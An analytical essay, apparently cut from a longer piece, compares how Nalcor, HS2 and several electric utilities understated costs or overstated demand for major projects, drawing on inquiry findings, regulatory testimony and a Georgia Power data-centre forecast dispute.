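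The board wanted Nalcor's latest figures, but Nalcor would supply only its estimates from November 2010, which were based on 5% to 10% of the engineering work, and it was slow to supply even those. The board's consultant, Manitoba Hydro International, nevertheless endorsed the dam in January 2012. The board declined to endorse it, reporting in March that the information was not detailed, complete or current enough for an answer. Dunderdale told the legislature that the board had "walked away from their responsibility", but LeBlanc thought its refusal entirely reasonable. His view seems right, because the board had to judge costs from an estimate that Nalcor was already replacing.

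The government then hired Manitoba Hydro International directly to review the updated estimate. At Nalcor's urging, the government narrowed the consultant's task and excluded what Nalcor called strategic risk. According to LeBlanc, nobody in government understood that this category included potential costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. Over successive drafts, the consultant softened or deleted its comments on the project's low contingency, and internal notes describe some of the changes as "politically astute". The final report, in October 2012, recommended the dam without mentioning the review's narrow scope. Seven months after the regulator had refused to endorse the project, ministers had an endorsement from the regulator's own consultant, which they treated as a central part of their checks.

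### What the $6.2 billion left out

The approved estimate consisted of $5,473 million for the work, $361 million for rising prices and $368 million for contingency. SNC-Lavalin, the project's engineering firm, had prepared much of the estimate for the work, and Nalcor had cut about $379 million from it.

Nalcor may have had a good reason for each cut, but it looked harder for items it thought were too high than for items that were too low. Suppose ten items will cost $100 million each, and the engineers estimate five at $110 million and five at $90 million. Their total of $1 billion is correct. Correcting only the five high estimates makes each of them more accurate but leaves the total $50 million too low. LeBlanc concluded that this kind of selective scrutiny biases an estimate as effectively as direct pressure.

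The contingency raised the estimate to P50, which means an even chance of staying within budget. That level suits a government with many projects, but Newfoundland and Labrador had only one of this size, priced at about $12,400 for each of its roughly 500,000 residents.

Even the P50 label overstated the budget's chance of being enough. Nalcor's risk consultant, Westney, separated tactical risks from strategic ones, such as protests, a delayed environmental approval or a shortage of experienced contractors. The $368 million covered only tactical risks, so the budget had an even chance of being enough only if the strategic risks cost nothing on balance. The project team recommended another $497 million for strategic risks, which would have taken the total to just under $6.7 billion. The $497 million was incomplete, because the team had estimated the cost of only four of the 33 strategic risks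 on its earlier list. Martin rejected the recommendation and, according to LeBlanc, did not tell the government or Nalcor's board about it.

In 2010, Nalcor gave a coherent reason for setting aside nothing for strategic risk. It put the likely exposure at $290 million, but it also expected possible savings of around $400 million and had a tactical contingency of 15%. By 2012, the tactical contingency was down to 6.7%, and the company's team was asking for $497 million for strategic risk. Contingency normally shrinks as a design advances, but the strategic exposure had not shrunk.

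The schedule had a similar problem. Westney calculated a 1% chance, later revised to 3%, that the station would deliver its first power by the announced date of July 2017. Nalcor kept the date and left out the cost of the oil that the island would have to burn during a delay.

LeBlanc found that Nalcor had "knowingly understated" the cost, and that optimism bias, strategic misrepresentation and political bias had all affected the estimate. He took these terms from Bent Flyvbjerg, who testified as an expert. The most direct support came from Nalcor's executive vice-president, Gilbert Bennett, who had nothing obvious to gain from his testimony about his own company. He told the inquiry that Nalcor had lowered cost estimates to help Emera, a Nova Scotia utility, win its own regulator's approval for a connecting cable, as McKenzie-Sutter reported in *Former CEO defends ‘good governance’ at Muskrat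 Falls overrun inquiry*. Emera's participation improved the chances of a federal loan guarantee, which Nalcor's executives considered essential.

### The last chance to stop

The province could still have cancelled the dam after approving it, without ruinous cost, until financial close on 29 November 2013, when Nalcor completed its borrowing under the federal guarantee. Contractors submitted their bids in the eleven months between approval and financial close. Nalcor had estimated the powerhouse and spillway at $752 million, but the lowest bids were about $400 million higher, enough to use up the whole contingency.

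The table sets out LeBlanc's findings on who had which figures.

| Date | Figure | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | $497m for strategic risk, on top of $6.2bn | Martin and the project team | Ministers, Nalcor's board, the public |
| April 2013 | Bids that exhausted the $368m contingency | Nalcor's managers | Ministers, the board |
| July to November 2013 | An increase of $600m to $800m | Martin, Bennett and the project team | Ministers, the board |
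| November 2013 | $6.53bn, an increase of about $300m | The federal government, its engineer and some provincial officials | The premier, ministers, the board |
| June 2014 | About $7.5bn | Nalcor's managers | The public, which heard $6.99bn |

On 1 November 2013, with Martin's approval, Nalcor confirmed in writing to the province's finance minister that the estimate was still $6.2 billion. Later that month, Martin told his chief financial officer, Derrick Sturge, to remove slides showing the $300 million increase from a board presentation.

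The federal government and the lenders relied on an independent engineer, who called the contingency aggressive in drafts dated 15 and 27 November. The engineer wrote that contingency on similar remote projects was typically two to four times as large. This passage was missing from the version of 29 November, the day of financial close. The engineer's involvement gave provincial ministers confidence, but their government saw only one of the early drafts, from July, and did not ask for the others.

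Martin disputes part of this account, calling it "incomprehensible" to suggest that he hid the $300 million increase. He points out that senior provincial officials and the federal government knew about it, and the chair of Nalcor's board testified that the board had discussed a figure of $6.5 billion before financial close. Dunderdale also recalled, in her final submission to the inquiry, that she had known. LeBlanc noted that her lawyer had conceded she might not have known, and he thought it more probable than not that Martin had told neither her nor her ministers. People's recollections leave it fairly open whether he told them.

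His answer does not address the larger figure. Even if everyone heard about the $300 million, that was half or less of the increase in Nalcor's internal reports. Martin told the inquiry that those numbers needed further testing. LeBlanc replied that an estimate from November 2012 could hardly be more reliable than one that included the actual bids.

Martin also preferred to keep the government informed orally. He testified that he considered this good practice and could not guarantee that anyone had recorded every conversation. When counsel raised Sturge's complaint of being "out of the loop", Martin answered, "If he's not in the loop, go get in the loop." Relying on oral briefings hurt him at the inquiry because, if he did pass on the higher figures, he had no record to prove it.

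### SNC-Lavalin's risk report

SNC-Lavalin also had a warning that it wanted Nalcor to hear. In April 2013 it used its own money to have a team of its staff review the risks. They listed 40 and valued each as follows:

Exposure = cost if it happens × probability × (1 − manageability)

Manageability is the share of the damage that good management could avoid. A $300 million problem with a probability of 60% and a manageability of 25% counts as $135 million of exposure. SNC-Lavalin's *Risk Review for Lower Churchill Project* (2013) gives a total exposure of $2.4 billion, or 39% of the budget. The nine largest risks, worth about $1.4 billion, included a shortage of bidders, too few beds for workers and a tight schedule for pouring concrete in winter.

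The team described its report as preliminary and put the margin of error at 60% either way. SNC-Lavalin also had an interest in recording its doubts, because Nalcor was taking over much of its role and the firm's project director feared that overruns would damage its reputation. Even so, the bottom of the team's range for possible extra costs was almost $1 billion, more than twice the contingency. The top was $3.8 billion, and by 2020 the cost had risen by $3.9 billion.

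Robert Card, who then ran SNC-Lavalin, told the inquiry's auditors that he had discussed the report with Martin that spring. Martin did not recall the conversation, according to iNFOnews' *Muskrat Falls cost overruns obvious soon after megaproject got underway*. Martin's successor, Stan Marshall, says in The Independent's *Major questions on SNC-Lavalin report remain unanswered* that SNC-Lavalin executives told him they had tried to present the report in 2013 but that "the report had not been accepted."

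LeBlanc found no definitive evidence that Nalcor received the report that year, but he found emails showing that members of the project team knew about it and deliberately did not ask for a copy. He thought the most likely reason was that it might become public. The report included a warning that it would enter the public domain once SNC-Lavalin published it. It dates from four months after approval, so it cannot show that anyone misled the cabinet in 2012, but it could have mattered a great deal before financial close.

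### Concealment and poor judgement

LeBlanc's findings against Nalcor vary in strength. He was firm that Martin and the project team had concealed information and steered the consultants' reports. On the contingency, he wrote only that Nalcor "knew, or ought to have known" that it was inadequate, which could equally describe carelessness. He called Martin's failure to disclose costs intentional but did not settle why Martin withheld them before financial close. He wrote that Martin either failed to see that the decision was not his to make or feared that the government would cancel the project.

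LeBlanc mostly faulted the politicians for poor judgement. They had in effect decided to build the dam before seeing a proper business case. They did no research on cost overruns at other large projects, and they trusted Nalcor without paying anyone qualified to question it. He called Nalcor's directors sincere and dedicated, but none had the experience to challenge its managers. At least two officials in the finance department knew about the $300 million increase and did not tell their minister, although he had recently asked about changes to the estimate.

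Dunderdale told the inquiry that if anyone had warned her of long delays and billions in extra costs, "there would be no Muskrat Falls with my name on it", according to Global News' *I didn’t question Muskrat Falls cost estimates, former premier tells inquiry*. She also denied that her government would have built the dam whatever happened, saying "Nobody was married to Muskrat Falls", according to iNFOnews. Her claim that she would have heeded a warning is plausible, but her government had turned down an independent review and then criticised its regulator for asking for better figures.

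Her predecessor, Danny Williams, who had launched the project, called some of the findings "blatantly incorrect", according to Global News' *Former premier Williams criticizes Muskrat Falls report that blamed his government*. He told VOCM, a Newfoundland radio station, that six years of thorough analysis had preceded the project and that LeBlanc was judging with hindsight. That objection is partly fair where LeBlanc blames Nalcor for not foreseeing low oil prices and weak demand, but much weaker where he relies on documents from 2012 and 2013, which show what people knew at the time.

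Martin's more serious complaint is that the inquiry chose mostly exhibits that reflected badly on the dam. He says it received nearly 6 million documents and entered about 4,500 as exhibits. The parties often saw these only a day or so before a witness testified. His complaint is a good reason to doubt any general picture of Nalcor drawn from the exhibits, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular finding, since one letter is enough to show what Nalcor told the finance minister on 1 November.

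### HS2 and the weakening of bad news

HS2's promoters kept some information from the public too. In January 2014 the transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, used a ministerial veto to block the release of a 2011 report in which the government's own project reviewers assessed the railway's risks. The Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, had ordered the government to publish it. McLoughlin argued that reviewers write more candidly in private. In 2018 two former managers of HS2 Ltd, the state company building the line, said it had understated the cost of buying land. The company denied this.

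But the best-documented failure at HS2 is that warnings became weaker on their way from the company to the cabinet. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), by the former permanent secretary Stephen Lovegrove, describes how this happened.

HS2 Ltd was entirely publicly funded, but its board had no government directors before the final go-ahead in 2020. Its managers gave the board long packs of papers with figures that kept changing. One director told an internal review in 2019 that the data formed "a veil behind which less good news becomes difficult to assess". Two years later, another review found the packs still unwieldy. Some of Lovegrove's interviewees thought that the board, and especially the managers, had become cheerleaders for high-speed rail. Officials at the Department for Transport briefed ministers using the same information,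 which experienced directors could not make sense of.

By 2019 the department knew that the existing budget was too small. Its most senior official is also its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending and must ask ministers for a written order before approving anything that fails certain tests, such as value for money. The department assessed HS2 against these tests four times that year. It acknowledged that the first phase, from London to the West Midlands, was not feasible within its funding, but concluded that spending could continue while ministers reconsidered the project. In 2020 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the same official had not told it in May 2019 that HS2 was in serious difficulty, although the committee had asked about the budget and timetable. In May 2019 the department was still discussing the new figures with the company.

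In the assessments, officials also judged value for money on the assumption that the government would build the second phase, north of Birmingham. They rated the first phase alone as poor value. Lovegrove considered the assumption reasonable because building both phases was settled policy, but he thought officials should have made it much clearer that the second phase's design was far less developed. The government later cancelled the second phase but is still building the first.

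The crucial advice went to the prime minister, the chancellor and the transport secretary on 21 January 2020. In it, officials openly described projects like HS2 as "inherently uncertain" and said they could not be confident that costs would stop rising. They also said that the proposed budget would absorb the cost increases seen on 70–75% of comparable projects, so ministers needed to worry only if HS2 performed as badly as the worst 25%.

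Lovegrove objected that nobody could make such a comparison reliably when the design was so immature. Even a sound figure of that kind would have given only the chance of exceeding the budget, not the likely size of the excess. Two railways can each have a 25% chance of going over budget, though one would go over by 5% and the other would cost twice its budget. Lovegrove lists estimates of £44.6 billion for 2020 and £82.2 billion for 2026.

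### Oakervee and Berkeley

When ministers read that advice, they already had an outside review of the project, which Boris Johnson's government had requested from Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd. Oakervee and almost all of his panel recommended building the full route. The prime minister and his two colleagues reached the same conclusion in early February 2020, and the government announced it on 11 February.

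Officials relied heavily on Oakervee's work and concentrated on whether to proceed. They did not set out other ways of building the same railway, such as delaying construction until the designs were further advanced or the contracts were better. Ministers therefore faced a choice between building HS2 and abandoning it, which made the case for building look stronger. Oakervee had recommended negotiating better prices before the government signed the main construction contracts. In *HS2 reset*, Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, says the previous government signed them without any improvement in price, though she belongs to a rival party and had good reason to stress this.

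Lord Berkeley, the panel's vice-chair, published a dissenting report in January 2020. He doubted the cost and schedule and thought HS2 Ltd incapable of managing the work. Lovegrove accepts that Berkeley's judgement has proved broadly right, and that his estimates were much closer to today's cost than the ones ministers relied on. He adds that there were good reasons to doubt Berkeley's method, which the panel had examined at length and rejected, and that Berkeley did not identify the causes of some later increases.

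This assessment is fair. A critic who predicts a high cost for partly mistaken reasons can still come closer to the actual cost than an official who follows the approved method, and ministers in 2020 could not know whose forecast would be closer. But a panel's vice-chair had said publicly that the company was not up to the job, and Oakervee had also dwelt on its weaknesses. Together, these opinions gave ministers a strong reason to ask officials for the option of a delay.

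James Stewart, an infrastructure specialist, reviewed HS2's governance for the government in 2025. He criticised the company's treatment of risk and the decision to award the main contracts before the designs were mature, and described political pressure to maintain momentum. The Department for Transport accepted all his recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Keir Starmer asks cab sec to examine damning HS2 review's implications*). Lovegrove, whose review followed from Stewart's, found that civil servants had badly underestimated the risks but saw no reason to doubt their integrity.

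In May 2026 Alexander told Parliament that the line between London and the West Midlands would cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion in 2025 prices. She expected the first trains to run from Old Oak Common, in west London, to Birmingham between May 2036 and October 2039, and the full service from Euston to start between May 2040 and December 2043. She blamed inflation for a third of the increase and attributed the rest to underestimation, inefficiency and past misunderstanding of the work. She also said that cancelling the line could cost almost as much as finishing it. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) says the range mixes price bases and puts the rise since 2020 at £35.9–37.2 billion excluding inflation. The department and HS2 Ltd do not expect to have a firm baseline until spring 2027.

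### Withholding, diluting and not asking

Nalcor had specific figures, such as the $497 million for strategic risk, that would have changed the budget if Martin had passed them on. Nobody has shown that HS2 Ltd or the department held back an equivalent figure before the go-ahead in 2020. Ministers were warned that HS2's costs might rise further, but the warning was easy to accept because it is true of nearly every large project and gives a minister no particular reason to stop one.

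In both cases the people at the top could have asked for more information. The provincial government did not request the independent engineer's drafts, and Nalcor's team did not want SNC-Lavalin's report. British ministers did not insist on seeing a slower way to build the railway. Sometimes people do not ask because they trust the answer they already have, as Dunderdale seems to have trusted Nalcor's. But not asking can also be useful, because managers do not have to disclose reports they never receive, and ministers can honestly deny knowing about higher estimates they never see.

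Responsibility is hard to assign when every level passes on slightly less than it knows and asks for slightly less than it needs, because the cabinet can then receive a badly misleading account without any one person having told a serious lie. HS2 looks more like this than Muskrat Falls does, where LeBlanc could identify who was responsible for particular omissions.

### What inquiry documents can prove

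A large overrun is weak evidence of lying, because selection can produce large overruns from honest forecasts. An internal document from the right date is much stronger, and Bayes' rule shows why:

Odds of deception afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the promoter deceived ÷ chance of it if the promoter was honest)

Consider an investigator who initially thinks a promoter is as likely to be deceptive as honest. If half of deceptive promoters and 30% of honest ones have a large overrun, finding an overrun raises the probability of deception only to about 63%. But suppose 20% of deceptive promoters leave behind a letter repeating an old estimate while their internal reports show a much higher one, and 1% of honest promoters do so by mistake. Finding such a letter raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever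 honest people rarely produce such evidence.

Documents show what people knew more clearly than why they acted. The Interstate 5 bridge staff may have withheld their draft estimate because it was unfinished, and Martin gave a similar reason for withholding his internal reports. That excuse is weaker for the letter of 1 November, because it assured a minister that nothing had changed. Bennett's testimony is rarer evidence because it also gives a motive.

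These cases don't show how common deception is, since governments rarely hold inquiries into projects that went well. Imagine 1,000 projects, of which 100 involved deception. If costs rise enough to prompt an inquiry in 30% of the deceptive cases and 5% of the honest ones, there will be 75 inquiries, and 30 of them will uncover deception. A reader of the inquiry reports would conclude that 40% of projects involve deception, when only 10% do.

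Politics also affects which projects are investigated. The government that set up the Muskrat Falls inquiry had inherited the dam from its political opponents, and Lovegrove too was reviewing decisions made under a previous government. Ministers have less reason to investigate a project that is still their own. A promoter who hides a serious risk that never materialises will probably finish close to budget, so nobody will look for emails that reveal the concealment.

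The two cases are only partly comparable. LeBlanc could question witnesses in public and compare their answers with their own emails. Lovegrove's short review relied on documents and private conversations, and it focused more on the civil service than on the company. LeBlanc found concealment and Lovegrove did not. That may reflect a real difference between Nalcor and the British officials, but LeBlanc was also much better equipped to find concealment.

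## How electricity demand forecasts justify power stations

A power station built for demand that never arrives can still earn a profit, unlike a railway with too few passengers, which loses money for its owner or for taxpayers. Regulators usually let a utility recover the approved cost of its plants from customers, so the customers pay for the surplus even though they did not make the forecast or choose the plant.

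In much of the United States, a privately owned utility has a local monopoly, and a state commission decides how much it may collect each year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the money a utility has invested in plant and not yet recovered from customers. Suppose a utility builds a $2 billion power station that will last 40 years, and the commission allows an 8% return on the rate base. In the first year, customers owe $50 million for depreciation and $160 million for the return, before fuel and wages. If the utility sells 40 million megawatt-hours, this adds $5.25 to the price of each. If demand grows less than forecast and the utility sells only 30 million, the commission can raise the charge to $7.00, and the utility still collects $210 million.

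Under this formula, shareholders therefore gain when the utility builds but not when customers save electricity instead. The Congressional Research Service (1984) reported to Congress that critics feared utilities would "expand plant as rapidly as possible" to enlarge their rate bases if they could charge customers for plants still under construction.

A commission can refuse costs it considers imprudent. It can also refuse the plant altogether, a check Newfoundland gave up when it exempted Muskrat Falls from regulation. But the commission's decision depends heavily on a forecast of need, which usually comes from the utility that wants to build the plant. Georgia law, quoted in the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* (2025), requires a finding that "there is or will be a need" for a plant.

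*The Politics of Energy Forecasting* (Baumgartner and Midttun, 1987) collects case studies from Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the United States. It covers two decades in which forecasters built more models, made them more complex and looked further ahead. The case studies treat a national forecast as the product of more than data and equations, so it matters who does the forecasting. If one utility keeps the customer records, runs the model and builds the plants, its planners' assumptions can go unchallenged. A ministry or city with its own model may question those assumptions before the utility signs contracts. Long horizons make such challenges harder, because critics cannot prove a twenty-year forecast wrong until long after the plant is finished.

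### Five reactors in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a consortium of publicly owned utilities. It had no shareholders, so the profit motive cannot explain why it built too much. Its planners believed that the Pacific Northwest was about to run short of electricity. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades after the Second World War, and the planners expected fast growth to continue. Demand doubles in about ten years if it grows at 7% a year, but takes 35 years to double at 2%.

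Regional planning figures from about 1974 showed shortages starting in 1983–84. If nobody built more than was already scheduled, the gap would reach about 18,400 megawatts by 1992–93, the output of some fifteen large reactors. WPPSS started one nuclear plant in 1971 and four more in 1975, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

Martorelli (2022), in the magazine Financial History, says that 88 utilities eventually backed the bonds for the last two plants, numbers 4 and 5, though many had hesitated. WPPSS sold $15 million of short-term notes in August 1974 and began preliminary work without the utilities' commitments. In June 1976 Donald Hodel, who ran the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, warned utilities that the agency might be unable to meet their needs by mid-1983 (Martorelli 2022).

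Forecasts that extend past growth leave out the price of electricity, which the new plants would raise. Suppose demand has a price elasticity of −0.5, so that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by about half a percent. If the price doubles, demand falls to 2⁻⁰·⁵, or 71%, of what it would have been. That would cancel about 17 years of growth at 2% a year. A utility that builds expensive plants to meet a forecast can therefore push demand below that forecast.

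The shortage did not come, and the region had surplus electricity through most of the 1980s. Planners later expected demand to grow by only 1.5% to 2% a year. After years of cost overruns, WPPSS cancelled plants 4 and 5 in 1982 and stopped work on plants 1 and 3. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utility districts and cooperatives had lacked the authority to sign the agreements behind the bonds for plants 4 and 5 (Financial History). The utilities withheld their payments in August, and WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion, the largest municipal bond default in American history at the time. The Bond Buyer puts the bondholders' eventual recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar.

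Investors bore so much of the loss on plants 4 and 5 because the court had released the utilities from paying. Customers still had to pay for plants 1 and 3. They had already put nearly $5 billion into the two unfinished plants, according to the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) report for 1985. Its board was still "convinced that growth will occur", but WPPSS never finished either plant.

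Energy forecasters were among the defendants when Chemical Bank and others sued for more than $7 billion, alleging everything from incompetence to fraud (Financial History). The SEC (1988), which regulates American securities markets, closed its investigation without enforcement action. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, blames management blunders and huge cost overruns as well as faulty forecasts. A better demand forecast might have persuaded more utilities to stay out of the last two reactors, though it would not have made the reactors cheaper to build.

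### Why Seattle said no

Seattle City Light, the city's utility, had to decide whether to buy a share in plants 4 and 5. According to *Energy 1990*, a page by the campaign group Nuclear Free Northwest, the utility carried out a study of the same name with five outside consulting firms, a citizens' committee and the city's policy office. The study was therefore only partly independent of the utility.

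In 1976 the city council turned down the share and chose conservation. City Light was to save enough electricity to cover half of its expected growth, with a target of 230 megawatts, according to *Seattle's Energy 1990*, an article in the trade magazine Public Power. If the target represents that half, the city still expected demand to rise by about 460 megawatts. Bonneville was warning of a regional shortage within seven years, while Seattle planned to meet part of its growth by insulating homes and using electricity more efficiently. City Light was also to use econometric models, which can relate demand to prices and incomes, and to plan for hydropower as a reserve in case the savings fell short.

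Several circumstances helped this counter-forecast prevail. The city owned the utility, so the council could refuse the share without persuading a regulator or a state government. City Light had taken part in the study, which made it hard to dismiss the result as the work of outsiders without data. The council could also compare the reactors with a specific alternative, and it decided before the city had invested in them. If demand had grown faster than expected, Seattle could have added generation later, but it could not easily have withdrawn from a half-built nuclear plant.

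It is unclear how much the forecast changed anyone's mind. A coalition opposed to nuclear power would have wanted the same decision whatever the study found. But the study gave undecided council members a reason to refuse, and it turned out to be right about that decision. Many of the utilities that did sign were small districts and rural cooperatives, few of which could have paid for five consulting firms.

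Seattle now faces a similar question about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and cloud services. Post Alley's opinion piece *WPPSS, We're Doing it Again?* (May 2026) describes Mayor Katie Wilson considering a moratorium on large ones. In Georgia, the utility has already won approval to build power stations for data centres.

### Two forecasts for Georgia

In January 2022 Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, foresaw no significant growth from data centres. By October 2023 it was asking its regulator for more capacity to serve them. In September 2025 it forecast that peak summer demand would rise from 17,288 megawatts in 2025 to 26,979 in 2031. That is growth of 7.7% a year, slightly faster than American utilities assumed before the 1970s.

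The Georgia Public Service Commission has a separate staff who argue the public's case before the five elected commissioners. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, gave the staff's two alternatives. One counted only large projects with signed contracts, and the other kept uncertain projects but discounted them more heavily. Subtracting their adjustments from the company's forecast gives these figures:

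| Summer peak, in megawatts | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power | 22,101 | 24,229 | 25,845 | 26,979 |
| Staff, heavier discounts | 20,557 | 22,155 | 23,392 | 24,237 |
| Staff, signed contracts only | 20,428 | 21,420 | 22,064 | 22,473 |

Even the lowest forecast had peak demand growing by 30% in six years, so both sides expected Georgia to need more electricity. Georgia Power asked to build or buy 9,885 megawatts of capacity. In separate testimony, *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) recommended that the commission approve 3,125 megawatts immediately, approve another 4,298 only as customers signed contracts, and reject the remaining 2,463.

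They estimated that customers would pay $50–60 billion over the lives of the plants that Georgia Power would own. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *PSC unanimously votes to approve Georgia Power's data center plan* (2025) repeats this figure as the cost to customers. That description is correct, but the customers include data centres, which would pay much of the cost if they opened.

If the planned data centers do not open, Georgia Power's other customers could pay more. The utility's full request for new capacity would add about $3.4 billion to its yearly costs by 2031. Spread over the electricity it expects to sell, this comes to about $20 a month for a typical household. If sales were a sixth lower, roughly the gap between the company's peak forecast and the one that counts only contracted customers, the monthly figure would be nearly $25.

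### Discounts and duplicate requests

For large projects, Georgia Power uses a simulation that gives each one a chance of failing at several stages. Leaving out delays, the average result for one project is roughly:

Expected load = announced load × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × M

The forecast counts each project's announced load multiplied by four figures: the chance that the developer chooses Georgia, the chance that it chooses Georgia Power as its supplier, the chance that the project opens, and the share of the announced load that it then uses. If these are 50%, 60%, 90% and 80%, a 500-megawatt data centre adds 108 megawatts to the forecast.

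Duplicate requests make P₁ especially hard to judge. A developer that wants one data centre can ask several utilities for electricity and build wherever it gets the best offer. If five utilities each enter the same 500-megawatt project with a P₁ of 50%, they will together plan for up to 1,250 megawatts. Their values of P₁ for one project should add up to at most 100%, but a utility can't check this without seeing its neighbours' lists. In slides for NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, the presenters proposed a shared database of large-load forecasts, which could expose duplicates.

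Georgia Power generally gave a P₁ of 50% to projects with no control over a site, and 100% to those with a site or just an option to buy or lease one. Trokey and colleagues proposed 25% for projects with no site and 50% for those with only an option. They pointed out that 33 of the 135 data-centre projects on the company's list had dropped off since the 2023 update, 16 of them because they were cancelled. Four others had only changed size, so the company may not have lost their load.

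Discounting also works less well when projects share risks. Suppose a utility lists twenty projects of 300 megawatts, each with a 40% chance of opening. The average outcome is 2,400 megawatts. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is about 660 megawatts, and the total will probably be fairly close to the average. But if all twenty depend on whether the AI boom lasts, the utility could face a 40% chance of 6,000 megawatts and a 60% chance of none. The average is still 2,400 megawatts, but that total cannot occur. Real projects fall between these extremes.

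A simpler method is to scale down the whole total using past experience. The *Direct Testimony of AJ Goulding*, filed with the same commission, cut Georgia Power's large-load projections to 25% and 37% of the original, leaving about 3,000 megawatts of new large load by 2028 and 5,700 in the longer term. Goulding notes that the Texas grid operator also reduces the forecasts it receives. The method does not require judging each project, but it assumes that future developers will behave like past ones.

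### What outsiders could not check

Georgia Power treats much of its customer data as a trade secret. The staff could see the numbers, but the public version of their testimony replaces the expected data-centre load with rows of Xs. Even the capital cost is blacked out in the main text of the testimony by Newsome and colleagues, though it appears in a footnote as "the Company's $20 billion capital investment".

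Readers can sometimes work out redacted figures from those left visible. Trokey and colleagues compared the large load that the company had expected in 2025 with what had appeared by the end of July. For the February 2025 forecast, they blacked out the expected and actual shares of the announced load but disclosed that the expected share was 13 percentage points, or 84%, higher than the actual share. The actual share must therefore have been about 13 ÷ 0.84, or 15%, and the expected share about 28%.

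That is a large error for a forecast made in the same year. The staff found bigger errors in older forecasts, and found that even the one completed that August was 16% too high. Some of the missing load could have come online after July, and only four large data centres were operating, so the comparison is a weak guide to 2031. But it gave Georgia Power little reason to assume that data centres would use more of their announced load than other industries did.

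Two Georgia nonprofits, Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface, asked on 17 December 2025 to see trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement. Two days later the commission's chairman, Jason Shaw, granted them a hearing on access but refused to reopen the evidence. The commissioners approved the power plants that same day, so any access would come too late to affect the decision.

Confidentiality can protect a utility's negotiating position, as it can a highway agency's. A technology company may also not want rivals to learn its expansion plans. The commission's staff can still check the figures for the public, but outsiders cannot judge how well the staff did this or test whether different assumptions would change the result.

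### Approval of the whole request

Georgia Power and the staff reached a settlement on 10 December 2025. Environmental groups had asked the commission to wait until 20 January, when two newly elected Democrats would be in office, but Shaw refused, although the legal deadline was not until March. On 19 December the commissioners, all Republicans, unanimously approved the full 9,885 megawatts.

The settlement did not resolve the dispute over the forecast, but it changed who would pay if the forecast was wrong. Georgia Power agreed to count a minimum amount of revenue from large customers in 2029, 2030 and 2031, whether or not it receives the money. This is supposed to keep a typical household's bill at least $8.50 a month lower than it would otherwise be. Robert Trokey, who had testified in November that the load was speculative, now supported approval because the company had accepted some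 of the risk.

Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) presents the $8.50 a month as savings of about $102 a year. The company usually calls this "downward pressure", which does not mean that bills will fall, as Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026) explains. If other costs added $20 a month, a household would pay $11.50 more even though the company had kept its promise.

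Shaw said that data centres or Georgia Power would pay for the new plants and that "Existing customers will not", according to a Georgia Public Service Commission statement. That is a strong claim to base on a three-year guarantee, since the new gas plants are expected to last 45 years. The staff had also warned that once the commission certifies a plant, it can hardly refuse the approved costs just because nobody needed the electricity.

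### The risk of building too little

Utilities have good reasons to plan for high demand. A gas plant takes years to build, and a severe shortage means blackouts. NARUC's *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting*, a guide from the association of state utility regulators, warns against both underbuilding, which threatens reliability, and overbuilding. If a planner knows the cost per megawatt of each mistake, a standard rule gives the best chance of running short to accept:

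Chance of a shortage = cost of surplus ÷ (cost of surplus + cost of shortage)

If a megawatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a megawatt of surplus, the planner should accept a 10% chance of a shortage and build to the P90 forecast. An honest planner would then have a surplus nine times out of ten, so a surplus alone does not show that the forecast was dishonest.

This argument is stronger for homes and hospitals than for data centres that do not yet exist. A utility has to meet demand from homes and hospitals during a heatwave, but it can tell a data centre developer to wait for a connection. The main risk of building too little for data centres is therefore that developers go to another state, not that there is a blackout. Losing them may still matter a great deal to Georgia Power and to towns that want the investment.

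Kim Greene, then Georgia Power's chief executive, argued that Georgia's rules already protected other customers. Greene (2026), in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia*, praised a system that lets the company plan "for today and for 20 years from today". The company also says that large customers will pay more than the cost of the equipment that serves them, which will help cover existing costs. That can work if the data centres arrive and pay enough, but outsiders would need to see the contracts to check the payments.

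### Events since the approval

The evidence for demand has become more convincing since the vote. In July 2026 executives of Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, said that customers had already claimed more capacity than it had sought the year before (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up*). By August Southern had contracts for 17,000 megawatts of large load across its companies. The largest recent contract, with OpenAI for a site near Savannah, was for 3,200 megawatts (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*). That is about 12% of the peak that Georgia Power had forecast for 2031.

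These contracts are much better evidence than a list of enquiries, and they weaken the staff's charge that the load was speculative. They do not show that the staff's plan would have left Georgia short, because it allowed the commission to approve more plants as customers signed, though it might have delayed some of them. Signed contracts can also overstate the capacity a utility needs. OpenAI's contract includes 1,000 megawatts of demand that OpenAI can reduce at peak times, so the site may need closer to 2,200 megawatts then.

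The commission approved the OpenAI contract in August (Pattanaik, 2026, *Georgia Power's supply contract with OpenAI gets regulatory nod*). Its Democratic members worried that the deal was risky for households (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*). Georgia Power said the deal would put $15 a month of downward pressure on bills, but outsiders could not test that figure because the public version of the contract was entirely redacted, according to Fortune.

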